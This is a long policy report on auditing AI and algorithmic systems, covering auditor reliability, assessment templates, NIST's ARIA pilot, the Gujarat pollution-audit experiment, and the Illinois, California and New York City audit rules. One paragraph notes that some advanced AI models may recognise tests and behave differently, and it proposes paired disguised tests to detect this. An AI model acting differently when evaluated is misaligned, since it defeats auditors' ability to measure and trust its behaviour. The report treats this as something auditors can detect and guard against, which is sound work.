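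### Why agreement does not show that either auditor is right

Kappa compares the auditors' judgments only with each other, so it doesn't detect errors that both make. Suppose investigators had pasted the same stock sentence into many files, and both auditors accepted it as a reason. Even if a later inquiry found that 20 of the 85 files they both passed had no real justification, agreement would still be 90 percent and kappa would still be 0.44.

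*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), on the use of language models as graders, distinguishes reliability from validity by the type of error that reduces each. Random errors reduce reliability by making results inconsistent, while systematic errors reduce validity by pushing results in the same direction each time. Adding auditors averages out random errors, but if they all apply the same bad rule, it only makes the wrong answer look more certain.

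Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* ("RAI" stands for responsible AI), encountered a systematic error of this kind when they used a language model to rate short stories about the harms of AI. They compared its ratings of 30 stories with a researcher's. Kappa, a measure of agreement, was 1 for whether a story was concrete but only 0.48 for whether the harm was severe. In every disagreement about severity, the model had rated the harm as severe and the researcher had not. Running the model again would probably have repeated the error.

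To find out which auditors are right, researchers need a reference that does not depend on the auditors' opinions. They can repeat the measurement independently, as researchers did with pollution audits in Gujarat, or give assessors cases with problems that the researchers already know about.

### A trial of an assessment template

Most methods for judging an impact assessment examine the report. *Roles of Standardised Criteria in Assessing Societal Impact of AI* (Skoric, Sileno and Ghebreab, 2024) reviews such methods from several fields. One grades privacy assessments on their planning, data collection, risk analysis and proposed remedies. A high grade shows that the assessors covered the expected topics, but they may still have missed the most serious hazard.

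A randomised trial could measure this directly. Researchers would first write case files on, say, four AI systems that a public body plans to use, each with the technical description, test results, staff instructions and contracts. They would plant ten hazards in each file, such as a threshold that flags far too many people or a complaints procedure that flagged people never hear about. They would also add ten features that look suspicious but are harmless, so that an assessor who objects to everything does not get a perfect score.

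The people who plant the hazards should not be the ones who wrote the template, because they may plant only hazards that its questions cover. Some hazards should deliberately fall outside those questions. Using real cases would make the files more realistic, but an assessor who recognises Amsterdam's model already knows how it failed, so the researchers should disguise or combine the cases.

They would then recruit 60 people who do this work and randomly assign 30 to use the template and 30 to review the files unaided. Random assignment matters because people who volunteer to use a template may be more careful than those who don't. Two scorers who do not know which group wrote each report would compare each report with the list of hazards, and the researchers would measure how closely the scorers agree. If an assessor reports a real hazard that nobody planted, a panel should add it to the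 list and have all the reports rescored.

With invented results, the comparison might look like this.

| Average per case file | Template | Unaided |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards covered by the template, out of 6 | 5.0 | 2.8 |
| Other hazards, out of 4 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| All hazards found, out of 10 | 6.0 | 4.8 |
| False alarms, out of 10 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Time taken | 90 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Agreement between assessors (kappa) | 0.35 | 0.20 |

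The template group found 1.2 more hazards per file. If assessors' averages have a standard deviation of 2, the standard error is 2 × √(1/30 + 1/30), or 0.52, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 2.2. The calculation treats each assessor's average over four reports as one observation.

The template also has drawbacks. Its users raised twice as many false alarms as unaided reviewers and found only half as many of the hazards it did not mention, perhaps because they stopped looking once they had answered every question. They also agreed with one another more, possibly in part because they shared the same blind spots. The template might still suit an organisation that can easily check each alarm. An organisation with an unusual system might do better with an unaided review, or by asking reviewers to write a page of their own ideas before they open the template.

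The template group also spent 40 minutes longer on each file, and the extra time alone might explain why it found more hazards. A third group that works without the template for 90 minutes would separate the effect of the template from the effect of the extra time.

No published trial of an AI assessment template has quite this design. In the classroom study in *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, every group had a template. *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template with AI Practitioners* (2024) compared its new template with a generic one, but the researchers filled in the reports before participants saw them, so the comparison could not show whether the template helps people find hazards.

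Nahar and colleagues randomly assigned 29 practitioners to groups and had each person complete two fairness sections of Microsoft's assessment template for a project of their own. Everyone did one section without help. For the other, some read ordinary AI-written stories about possible harms, and the rest read "sticky" stories, written to be concrete, severe and surprising. In one sticky story, an algorithm postpones repairs to a lift because only one employee, who is disabled, uses it. The researchers report that people who read sticky stories spent ten times longer identifying harms than those who read ordinary ones, and named five times as many new categories of harm.

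Because everyone used the template, the study tested only the stories. Participants also worked on their own projects, which made the task realistic but left the researchers without a list of the true hazards. They could count the harms people named, but could not tell how many were false alarms or which hazards everyone missed.

### What a trial leaves out

A trial can show that people can find more hazards with a template, but not that they will use it properly at work, or that anyone will fix what they find. Assessors in a trial receive a complete file and have time to read it, while those in a company may have to ask a busy colleague for the test results and may have a manager who wants to launch within days.

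Before their experiment, Nahar and colleagues spent about 22 hours observing meetings and working sessions at a technology organisation that had assessment templates, workflows and training. Most data scientists ignored the templates. One person filling in a design template skipped the sections on fairness and validation. A developer said she would use the assessment templates only if the organisation made her. Another team filled them in after the work was finished, to show clients that it had complied. A laboratory trial would not have detected this behaviour, though the researchers observed only one organisation and could not record the meetings.

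The recruits can also differ from ordinary staff, because people who care about AI ethics are more likely to volunteer for a study of it. Nahar and colleagues therefore advertised a study of machine-learning evaluation in general, received 291 responses and screened out people with a strong interest in responsible AI. Anyone testing a template could do the same, then run a second trial in which entire departments are chosen at random to adopt the template for real projects.

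### An assurance framework and its first tests

In January 2026, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University released *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, which presents a method for outside assessors and an early test of it. They use "assurance" to mean a review that covers both how an organisation built a system and how the system turned out, and that aims to improve the system along the way.

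The researchers started from five requirements: the method should examine both process and outcomes, cover every stage and everyone involved, give clear instructions, recommend improvements, and come with evidence that it works. An earlier review by some of the same researchers had found that about two-thirds of tools for responsible AI came without even suggestive evidence that they worked.

The framework has four parts. A responsibility chart lists who should do what at each stage, from deciding whether the system is worth building to monitoring it in use. An interview guide has questions for leaders, designers, developers, deployers, users and affected communities. A grading table, the "maturity matrix", describes four levels of practice, from "lagging" to "industry-leading", and assessors use it to grade process and outcome separately for each topic. For example, a team that never considered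 how staff do the job today would get the lowest grade for process on that topic. Assessors then use a report template to reach an overall grade, which shows whether they had enough access and, if so, whether the system falls below basic expectations, meets them or follows best practice.

The researchers tried the framework on two real systems, each in an organisation with more than 1,000 employees. They interviewed four people at a private company about a tool that labelled business documents, which the company had already abandoned. They also interviewed seven people at a public agency about a tool to help allocate housing assistance, which was still being tested. Finally, they presented the framework for ten minutes to six specialists in AI assurance, auditing or governance and asked for their opinions. Five of the six had worked for large financial or car companies.

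The interviews did reveal problems. The document tool existed largely because business leaders wanted to show that they were doing something with AI, although there was little evidence that the tool was feasible. Nobody had properly consulted its intended users, and one designer described "building something that no one was asking for". At the housing agency, a user wanted to know how the model affected people later on but had no way to find out.

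These findings suggest that the framework may be useful, but the tests were undemanding. The company had already dropped the document tool, so the people interviewed knew it had failed and had had time to think about why. The researchers also used those interviews to design the grading table and correct the interview guide, so the first system could not serve as an independent test of either. They had no comparison group, so they could not tell whether experienced auditors would have found the same problems by asking their usual questions.

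The pilots also tested only part of the method. The team would need data, performance results and documentation to grade outcomes, but it collected none of these for either system. It interviewed nobody from the affected communities, and one housing worker doubted that people in need of housing would understand the questions. The researchers applied the framework themselves, so the pilots cannot show whether people outside the team could use it.

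It is also unclear whether the method is reliable. Two researchers separately coded three interview transcripts and largely agreed on the themes, but this did not test whether two teams would give the same system the same grade. Three of the six specialists expected errors, partly because assessors' judgements might be inconsistent. The simplest next test would be to give two teams the same evidence and compare their grades topic by topic.

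The specialists judged a presentation of the framework and had not used it themselves. The researchers found them through their own contacts and those contacts' recommendations. A university centre sponsored by the accounting firm PwC helped fund the work, and accounting firms stand to gain if assurance becomes common. Even so, one specialist could not "fathom" any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance.

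Kim and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and call their evidence exploratory. They say that measuring effectiveness would require a randomised study over several years, in which some organisations use the framework and act on its advice while others carry on as before.

### Differences between a test and real use

Even a reliable test with well-chosen indicators can give the wrong answer if people use the system differently from the testers. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes a pilot in which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) examined this problem. Five organisations submitted seven applications. NIST tested the applications with a fixed list of prompts, then with people who tried to make them fail, and finally with people who used them for ordinary tasks. NIST (2025) published risk scores for three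 examples, on a scale where 10 is the worst.

| Application and task | Fixed prompts | People trying to make it fail | People doing ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: plan a trip | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| B: discuss a TV series without spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| C: plan a meal | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications with one another because they did different tasks, but each row is informative on its own. Application A seemed almost free of problems with fixed prompts but did worse with people, while Application C did poorly with fixed prompts and better with people. The tests with people included extra questions, but the pattern remains when we average only the five questions common to all three tests. A's score then rises from 0.72 with fixed prompts to 2.13 in ordinary use, and C's falls from 6.30 to 2.84. Because scores can shift in either direction,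 an auditor cannot correct a laboratory result by adding a standard margin.

The fixed prompts may explain much of this. The trip planner had only five and the meal planner only eight, some of them awkward, such as a request for hamburgers and hot dogs for a vegetarian. Ordinary users may rarely ask for anything so difficult.

Judgements about the conversations also varied. In ordinary use, trained annotators gave application B a risk score of 3.58, while the score from its users' questionnaires was 5.00. For application A, users were more positive than the annotators. NIST also had annotators record whether an application had broken its rules. Before the annotators calibrated their judgements against one another, 29 percent of their definite answers were "yes", compared with 18 percent in the calibrated set. The calibrated set was much smaller, so calibration may not account for the whole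 difference.

The validity of the TV task also depends on whether spoilers are a good substitute for information that an application should keep secret, such as personal data. NIST chose spoilers because they are harmless, but an application that protects the ending of a series may still reveal someone's medical history. Only a comparison of how well applications protect both kinds of information would show whether the substitute works. In September 2026 NIST published a manual for planning further evaluations of this type.

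Other research also suggests that results do not transfer easily. *Bias in Language Models* (2024) compared standard bias tests, many built on contrived scenarios, with tests based on realistic uses. Bias in one realistic use was largely uncorrelated with bias in another, so a model that writes even-handed bedtime stories may still write biased references. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) rated 11 tests of AI models on eight aspects of real use, and every test scored zero on one aspect, verification.

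People change their behaviour when they know someone is watching. Caseworkers may read files more carefully during an audit, and some advanced AI models show signs of recognising tests and may act differently when they do. A clean result could then apply only to how the system behaves during the audit. Brundage and colleagues ask auditors to protect "ecological validity", how closely a test resembles real conditions, and to stop auditees from tailoring their systems to the audit criteria.

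Evidence that a model recognised a test does not prove that the recognition changed the result. Auditors can check by running pairs of tasks that differ only in clues that they are tests, such as an implausible name or an unusually tidy file. If a model breaks a rule in 2 percent of the obvious tests and 6 percent of the disguised ones, the obvious tests understate the problem. If the rates are equal, the clues probably made little difference, although the model may have recognised the disguised tests too.

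Auditors can also compare test results with records of real use, since nobody staged those cases. For a benefits system, they could check whether error rates in the decision logs match those in the test. Secretly adding invented claimants to the queue would test both the software and the staff more strictly, but it would take up investigators' time and could delay payments to real people. Auditors would therefore need to get the city's consent and keep the sample small.

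## Who chooses, pays and checks the auditor

Even with a valid and reliable method, an auditor may write a false report if they have a reason to. Organizations choose and pay the auditors for most third-party audits of their algorithms, so an auditor who reports many faults may lose the client to one who reports fewer. The best evidence on how to reduce this bias comes from an experiment on factory pollution audits in India.

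### How clients influence their auditors

When the evidence is ambiguous, an auditor can please a client without lying, by accepting the client's explanation, skipping an awkward test or describing a serious fault as minor. The auditor may not notice the bias.

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) collects evidence on these pressures from other fields. Car owners who can choose their inspector tend to pick a lenient one, and they are significantly less likely to return to an emissions station that has failed their car. A strict station therefore loses business even if nobody offers a bribe.

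Selling other services to the same client adds to the pressure. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned both consulting and audit fees from Enron, an energy company that overstated its profits by $1.5 billion. Financial auditors tend to produce worse audits for clients willing to buy other services from them later. One study found no such effect on expert reports for companies facing a takeover, so the damage may depend on the type of work.

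Long relationships can also make auditors lenient. In nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers, inspectors were easier on businesses they had inspected before. But a new auditor has to learn how the client's systems work. Raji and colleagues found mixed evidence for compulsory rotation of auditors. In one study, changing the partner in charge of a financial audit had few benefits, although companies corrected more of their past accounts in the two years after the change. The new partners may have noticed errors that the old ones had missed.

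An auditee can shape an AI audit, as two hiring software companies did. Pymetrics helped frame the questions its auditors asked, in what the auditors called a "cooperative audit". HireVue controlled the scope of its audit by the consulting firm ORCAA, and readers had to sign a confidentiality agreement to see the report. Raji and colleagues argue that an audit may be no different in practice from an internal one if the auditee chooses and pays the auditor, sets the scope and access, and has few obligations afterwards.

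Much of this research compares auditors who already worked under different conditions, so other differences between them may explain part of the results. Randomly assigning auditors to conditions removes that problem.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. In the part of the system that the experiment covered, each plant hires and pays a private firm to audit it. The firm visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the state regulator.

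Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose the right to work. Despite these rules, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost roughly 40,000.

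*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment, run with the regulator in 2009 and 2010, that tested a different arrangement. It covered all 473 plants subject to this type of audit in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to new rules, and the other 240 continued as before.

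| | Usual rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | The plant chooses its auditor | The researchers assign an auditor at random |
| Payment | The plant negotiates a fee | A central fund pays 45,000 rupees per audit |
| Checking | Very little | Independent engineers repeat 20 percent of the readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, more accurate auditors earn more |

For the repeat measurements, called backchecks, engineers from independent colleges arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit, and measured the same pollutants at the same points in the same way. Their colleges never audited plants of this type, so the engineers had no clients to please.

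To reward accuracy, the researchers subtracted the backcheck reading from the auditor's reading for each pollutant and divided the result by the standard deviation of the backcheck readings. If an auditor reported 95 units, the backcheck found 125 and the standard deviation was 60, the score would be −0.5. The researchers averaged these scores across pollutants, giving water and air equal weight. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The bonuses did not raise the average fee, which stayed at 45,000 rupees.

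Near the end of the second year, the engineers also backchecked plants under the usual rules. The auditors there did not know they might be checked, and the results did not affect their pay. They had falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the legal limit. Many of these reported readings were just below the limit, where they were probably less conspicuous than very low ones.

Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or 80 percent, to about 6 percent of readings. Fifteen audit firms worked under both sets of rules that year. The improvement remained when the researchers compared each firm's reports under the new rules with its own under the old ones, so better auditors joining the scheme could not explain it.

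About six months after the last audit visits, an independent survey also found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because accurate reports exposed them to the most severe penalties. The regulator could order a plant's electricity cut off, and it reserved its harshest measures for plants far above the limit.

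### Why the parts cannot be separated

Every plant under the new rules got all the changes, so the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from assigned auditors, central payment, backchecks or rewards. Testing every combination of just the first-year changes would have required eight groups of about 59 plants each. The researchers found some evidence that the rewards helped in the second year, but it did not come from random assignment.

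Duflo and colleagues expected the parts to depend on one another. Without checks, auditors could simply have pocketed a higher fee. Backchecks would have been weaker if plants still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still have attracted clients. Random assignment would have achieved little if the fee were too low to pay for the measurements.

This account fits research on hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, where higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high. A government that adopted only backchecks, or only central payment, therefore could not count on an 80 percent fall in false reports.

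Plants in the experiment could also mislead honest auditors. Under both sets of rules, plants knew the audit dates in advance and could run their pollution controls harder on those days. Raji and colleagues describe a similar pattern in 205 English hospitals, which patients found cleaner during inspection periods.

### How far the result carries to AI

Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other industries or countries. But an AI auditor who depends on a developer for the next contract has the same reason to be lenient as an auditor who depends on a dye factory. The backchecks, however, are difficult to copy in AI auditing.

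A backcheck works best when two honest people measuring the same thing would get nearly the same answer. Impact ratios under New York City's hiring law fit this well, because a second auditor can recalculate them from the original applications. A city could also backcheck an audit of its fraud score by having new investigators review a random sample of the benefit claims used in it, but investigators would disagree with each other more often than engineers using the same instruments.

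A conclusion such as "the company manages catastrophic risk adequately" is much harder to backcheck. The Center for Democracy and Technology says in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) that it remains "notoriously difficult" to build AI evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to. Two auditors can therefore disagree about such a conclusion without either being dishonest. Paying auditors to agree could also discourage them from reporting problems that others have missed.

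A backcheck that repeats the auditor's own procedure, as in Gujarat, can expose invented readings but not a flaw in the procedure.

AI systems can also change between the audit and the backcheck. The median gap in Gujarat was ten days, long enough for a company to replace a model or rewrite its instructions, so the company would have to keep a copy of the audited version, its settings and the data the auditor used.

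Random backchecks are also less effective when an auditor files few reports. If an auditor files five false reports a year and a regulator backchecks a random fifth of all reports, the chance of checking at least one false report is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent. An auditor with one client and one report a year would face a backcheck only once every five years on average. Because so few companies develop the most capable models, a regulator would have to check most or all of their audits to have a similar effect.

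Industrial plants in Gujarat probably cut pollution because they expected the regulator to act on accurate reports. Honest audits of AI systems would have less effect if nobody had the power or the will to act on them.

### Payment by the auditee, a levy, a regulator or an insurer

Raji and colleagues compared 13 audit systems in fields such as food, medicine and finance. Ten involve third parties. The auditee chooses and pays the auditor in six of those, including organic food labels and company accounts. A regulator does so in the other four, including nursing home inspections.

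The regulators are independent, but the audits they pay for have narrower coverage. Four of the six systems in which the auditee pays cover every organisation subject to the rules, but only one of the four in which a regulator pays does so. In the other three regulator-funded systems, auditors respond to complaints or signs of risk.

| Who pays | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The auditee | The system can grow without public money | The auditor wants the client to hire it again |
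| The industry, through a levy | No single company controls an auditor's fee | Companies may control the fund together |
| A regulator | The auditor works for the body that will use the report | Budgets and expertise are often limited |
| An insurer | The insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk | It has little reason to look for harms that never lead to a claim |

Changing who pays achieves little if the audited company still chooses the auditor. It could use money from a levy to hire the most lenient firm on the list. An assigned auditor on a fixed fee might also do as little work as possible, which is one reason the Gujarat experiment needed backchecks. The experiment does not show how to finance an audit fund permanently, because the researchers raised the money themselves.

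Independent regulators can still miss serious problems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested face recognition software for years without comparing demographic groups. After outside researchers published their own audit, the institute found that Asian and African American people could be up to 100 times more likely than White men to be misidentified.

An insurer would want an accurate estimate of the chance that a chatbot leads to a costly lawsuit. It would care less about a hiring tool that wrongly rejects thousands of people who never find out why. Insurers can also exclude a risk from their policies instead of paying someone to examine it. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide insurers' requests about AI exclusions quickly, so that companies know what their insurance covers.

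They also suggest that large customers in sensitive fields could pay for audits, or that several sources could share the cost. They do not recommend any one model, because there is little evidence on how the alternatives perform, and they cite the Gujarat study as one of the few exceptions. In January 2026 they called for progress towards alternatives by the end of the year, before the industry got used to auditees paying.

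### The Illinois and California laws

Illinois and California both passed laws on AI auditors in 2026. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that California and New York already had safety and reporting rules for large AI developers, but Illinois went further by requiring an independent audit every year. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

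| | Illinois act | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main date | Audits from 1 January 2028 | Compulsory registration from 1 January 2029 | State must set criteria by 1 January 2028 |
| Who has a duty | Large developers must hire an auditor | Auditors of compliance with state law must register | Auditors who want a state designation must qualify |
| Payment | Developer may pay, but not according to the result | Auditor may accept reasonable pay | Assessed company may pay market rates, but not according to the result |
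| Independence | No financial interest in either direction | No conflicting interests or audits of one's own work | No control by the assessed company |
| Oversight of auditors | No regular review | Complaints, investigations, removal from the register | Procedures for suspending or ending a designation |

#### Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of developers that have trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as help with making biological weapons. A company that later meets these criteria has 90 days before the audit requirement applies.

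The auditor judges whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's rules on planning and disclosure, including the requirement to follow its own plan. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls. The act does not require the auditor to judge separately whether the models are safe, so a developer could pass with a weak plan that it follows carefully.

The developer must let the auditor see all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The auditor's report must describe the methods, the information the auditor reviewed and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

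The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive a redacted copy, and the audit provisions give them no right to the full report. This is a weakness because they cannot easily judge whether the company's redactions are justified.

The Illinois act does not require developers to change auditors periodically, and it sets no explicit limit on auditors' consulting work for the developers they audit. A developer that fails to get an audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue. The act sets no penalty for an auditor who writes a false report.

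From 1 January 2027, large developers must also file a yearly disclosure statement and pay a share of the state's costs of administering the act. This payment does not fund the audits.

#### California

California's AB 1405 regulates auditors but does not require any company to have an audit. The final text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), covers audits of the controls, processes or systems that an organisation needs to comply with state law. From 2029, only registered auditors may offer, sell or carry out these audits. They must tell the state which standards they use and the basis for any claims they make about how accurate their methods are. The state will publish this information, though auditors may redact trade secrets.

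Auditors may not audit a system they materially helped to design or run. They also may not assign anyone to the audit who, in the past 12 months, held a job at the auditee with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with the auditee for 12 months after the audit, but the final law bars them only during the audit.

Each report must describe the audit's limits, including important gaps in the evidence or access. Auditors must keep their supporting documents for ten years. Members of the public can report misconduct. The state can investigate an auditor and remove them from the register, but before the removal it must give them notice and a chance to correct the problem or contest the decision.

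Licensed accountants count as meeting the law's independence rules if they follow their own profession's standards. If the state finds that an accountant in good standing has broken the law, California's accountancy board investigates. This avoids duplicate rules but relies on standards that were not written for AI.

The agency responsible for the register expected it to cost $5 million to $10 million a year under a 2025 version of the bill, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). The final law lets the agency charge auditors enough to cover its reasonable costs. If few auditors register, the fees could be high enough to put small firms and non-profits at a disadvantage.

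SB 813 creates an optional designation, "independent verification organization", for auditors with expertise in AI risks. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state to develop the criteria with working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Designated auditors must report each year on their methods and on changes to their funding. No company has to use one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the court may consider an audit that followed the state's standards, but the audit does not settle the case.

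#### Comparison with the Gujarat rules

Illinois and California have not adopted any part of the Gujarat package. Auditees can still choose and pay their auditors, no law requires random backchecks, and no auditor earns more for being accurate. Both states ban or restrict some conflicts of interest, but Gujarat's usual rules also included certificates, a limit on repeat audits and the threat of losing the right to audit, and auditors working under them still falsely reported 29 percent of readings as compliant.

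Banning fees that depend on an audit's result leaves the most common pressure on auditors in place. The auditor gets this year's fee whatever the report contains, but a client that dislikes the report can hire someone else next year.

#### Federal proposals

Federal law could eventually replace some of the Illinois requirements. The act lets developers comply by following a federal law or set of rules that the state has designated, but only if it requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois. MLex (2026) reported on 10 September that federal legislation remained stalled.

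Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals from members of Congress, none of which was law by 4 December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up evaluations of advanced AI. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, so the companies would not choose those evaluators. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

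### Who audits the auditors

One existing check on auditors is the international standard ISO/IEC 42006:2025, which sets requirements for organisations that audit and certify others under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI. It adds AI-specific requirements to the general rules on competence and impartiality for certification bodies. National accreditation bodies can use it to assess certifiers before and after recognising them.

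This subjects certifiers to an outside check, but their clients still choose and pay them. The certificates also concern how an organisation manages AI, so they are weak evidence that a particular fraud score or hiring tool treats people fairly.

Financial auditing offers a stronger model. After the Enron scandal, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors of listed companies, sets standards and can punish misconduct. Raji and colleagues cite a study of foreign companies registered with the US financial regulator, which found that auditors produced better audits in countries where the board could inspect them. The countries may have differed in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment, but it supports the same conclusion.

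Raji and colleagues propose a similar board for AI, either within a public agency or as a separate public-interest body. The board could decide whether auditors must rotate, ban them from selling other services to the organizations they audit, and discipline those who break the rules. Brundage and colleagues prefer a non-profit whose standards would need government approval. They hope it could keep pace with the industry and still have enough authority to withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

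An oversight body that only reads reports would miss the kind of cheating that Duflo and colleagues found, because an invented reading can look normal. The body would need to repeat some tests or compare the report with original records. It should also not compete for the audits it checks, just as the colleges in Gujarat did not audit the type of plant they visited for backchecks. Otherwise it could gain clients by being lenient or by discrediting a competitor.

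An earlier version of California's SB 813, analysed by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, would have had a commission develop procedures for suspending auditors and criteria for designating the most capable ones. The final law gives related tasks to an existing agency. BSA, a software industry association, had argued that the state should first establish where independent verification is necessary, and warned against favouring particular methods before the field had matured. It also argued that SB 813 contained too little on the quality of auditors. The state could answer part of that criticism by writing demanding criteria before the 2028 deadline.

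### Strict independence and the small pool of experts

Strict rules could exclude many of the people who understand advanced AI. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January that only a few hundred people were evaluating such systems full time at specialised non-profits and government institutes. Many other experts own shares in AI companies or have recently worked for one. Former employees of private companies may be unable to sell their shares quickly.

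Limits on how much an auditor can depend on one client create a similar problem. In other fields, an auditor's independence comes into question when more than 10 or 15 percent of its fees come from one client. Under a strict 10 percent limit, an auditor would need at least ten clients, which would be hard to find among the few companies that develop the most advanced models.

Brundage and colleagues argue that the strictest conflict-of-interest rules can apply to the people who control an audit's conclusion. The lead auditor would own no shares in the audited company, while specialists with a conflict could work on a narrow technical question and disclose their interests. For example, a recent employee could explain how the company's monitoring software works but would not decide whether it is adequate. Requiring the lead auditor to sign the findings would give them more reason to check the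 specialists' work rather than merely lend their name to it. Auditors could also take clients outside frontier AI to reduce their dependence on any one developer.

The pool of auditors can also grow, because accounting firms, law firms and security testers already have some of the necessary skills and could work with AI specialists. In Gujarat, more auditors volunteered to work under the new rules than the researchers needed, despite the backchecks, probably because the fee was almost twice the usual average. Better pay and steady funding may therefore attract more auditors than strict rules deter, though training an expert in advanced AI takes longer than recruiting a firm that already knows how to measure pollution.

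The shortage of experts is a weaker excuse for using less independent auditors when the system is an ordinary one. Checking a benefits model or a hiring tool mainly requires statistics, knowledge of the law and careful reading of case files, and many people with those skills have never worked for an AI company. A regulator could require full independence for these audits now and allow narrow, published exceptions where the necessary expertise is scarce.

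## Whether audit laws are obeyed and change systems

Even with strictly independent auditors, an audit law protects people only if it covers the right systems, organisations obey it, someone corrects those that don't, and decisions improve as a result. Checking each condition requires different data. Much of this data is missing for New York City's Local Law 144, which requires a yearly bias audit of certain hiring tools. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced the law since 5 July 2023.

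| Step | Question | Data needed | What New York has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Which employers use a tool that needs an audit? | A list of tools and how employers use them | No list |
| Compliance | Which of them published a valid audit? | All audit reports in one place | Reports scattered across employers' websites |
| Enforcement | Does the city find and correct violations? | Complaints, inspections, penalties | Incomplete complaint records, few inspections |
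| Effect | Do applicants face less discrimination? | Hiring outcomes with and without the audit duty | No such comparison |

### Which tools need an audit

The law covers software that "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way.

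Suppose two employers buy the same software to score applicants. The first gives the score 60 percent of the weight and an interview 40 percent. The second reverses the weights. Only the first needs an audit, although the software may disadvantage the same people at both companies.

Each employer decides whether its tool is covered and doesn't have to report a tool it considers exempt. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) recommends covering any system that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, however much weight the employer gives it. More employers would then need audits, including some whose tools have little influence on hiring. But an inspector could determine whether a tool was covered by looking at the software, without reconstructing how managers made their decisions.

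### The search of 391 employers' websites

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for audits as a job seeker would. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its pages on two job sites. The researchers checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask about any audits they had missed, and found two more this way.

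| Employers | Number searched | Published an audit | Published a notice to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| With openings in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without openings there at the time | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had published both documents. The count of notices is probably too low, because employers may send notices to applicants by email or post, and the students did not apply for jobs.

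The sample does not represent all employers in the city. The researchers drew it at random from a list made up mainly of companies that had hired Cornell graduates or offered many internships. The list also included employers whose audits the researchers already knew about, which would tend to raise the share with an audit.

Published audits were still rare a year later. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every report they could find by early November 2024. They found 44 reports, covering 116 audits, and estimated that about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, had one.

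### Null compliance

The 95 percent of employers without a published audit did not necessarily all break the law. Some may use no automated tool, or only tools that the law exempts. Others may be unaware of the law, still be looking for an auditor, have posted the report where nobody can find it, or have decided to keep a bad result private.

Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". Each employer has either complied or not, but an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell which, because the employer may not have needed one.

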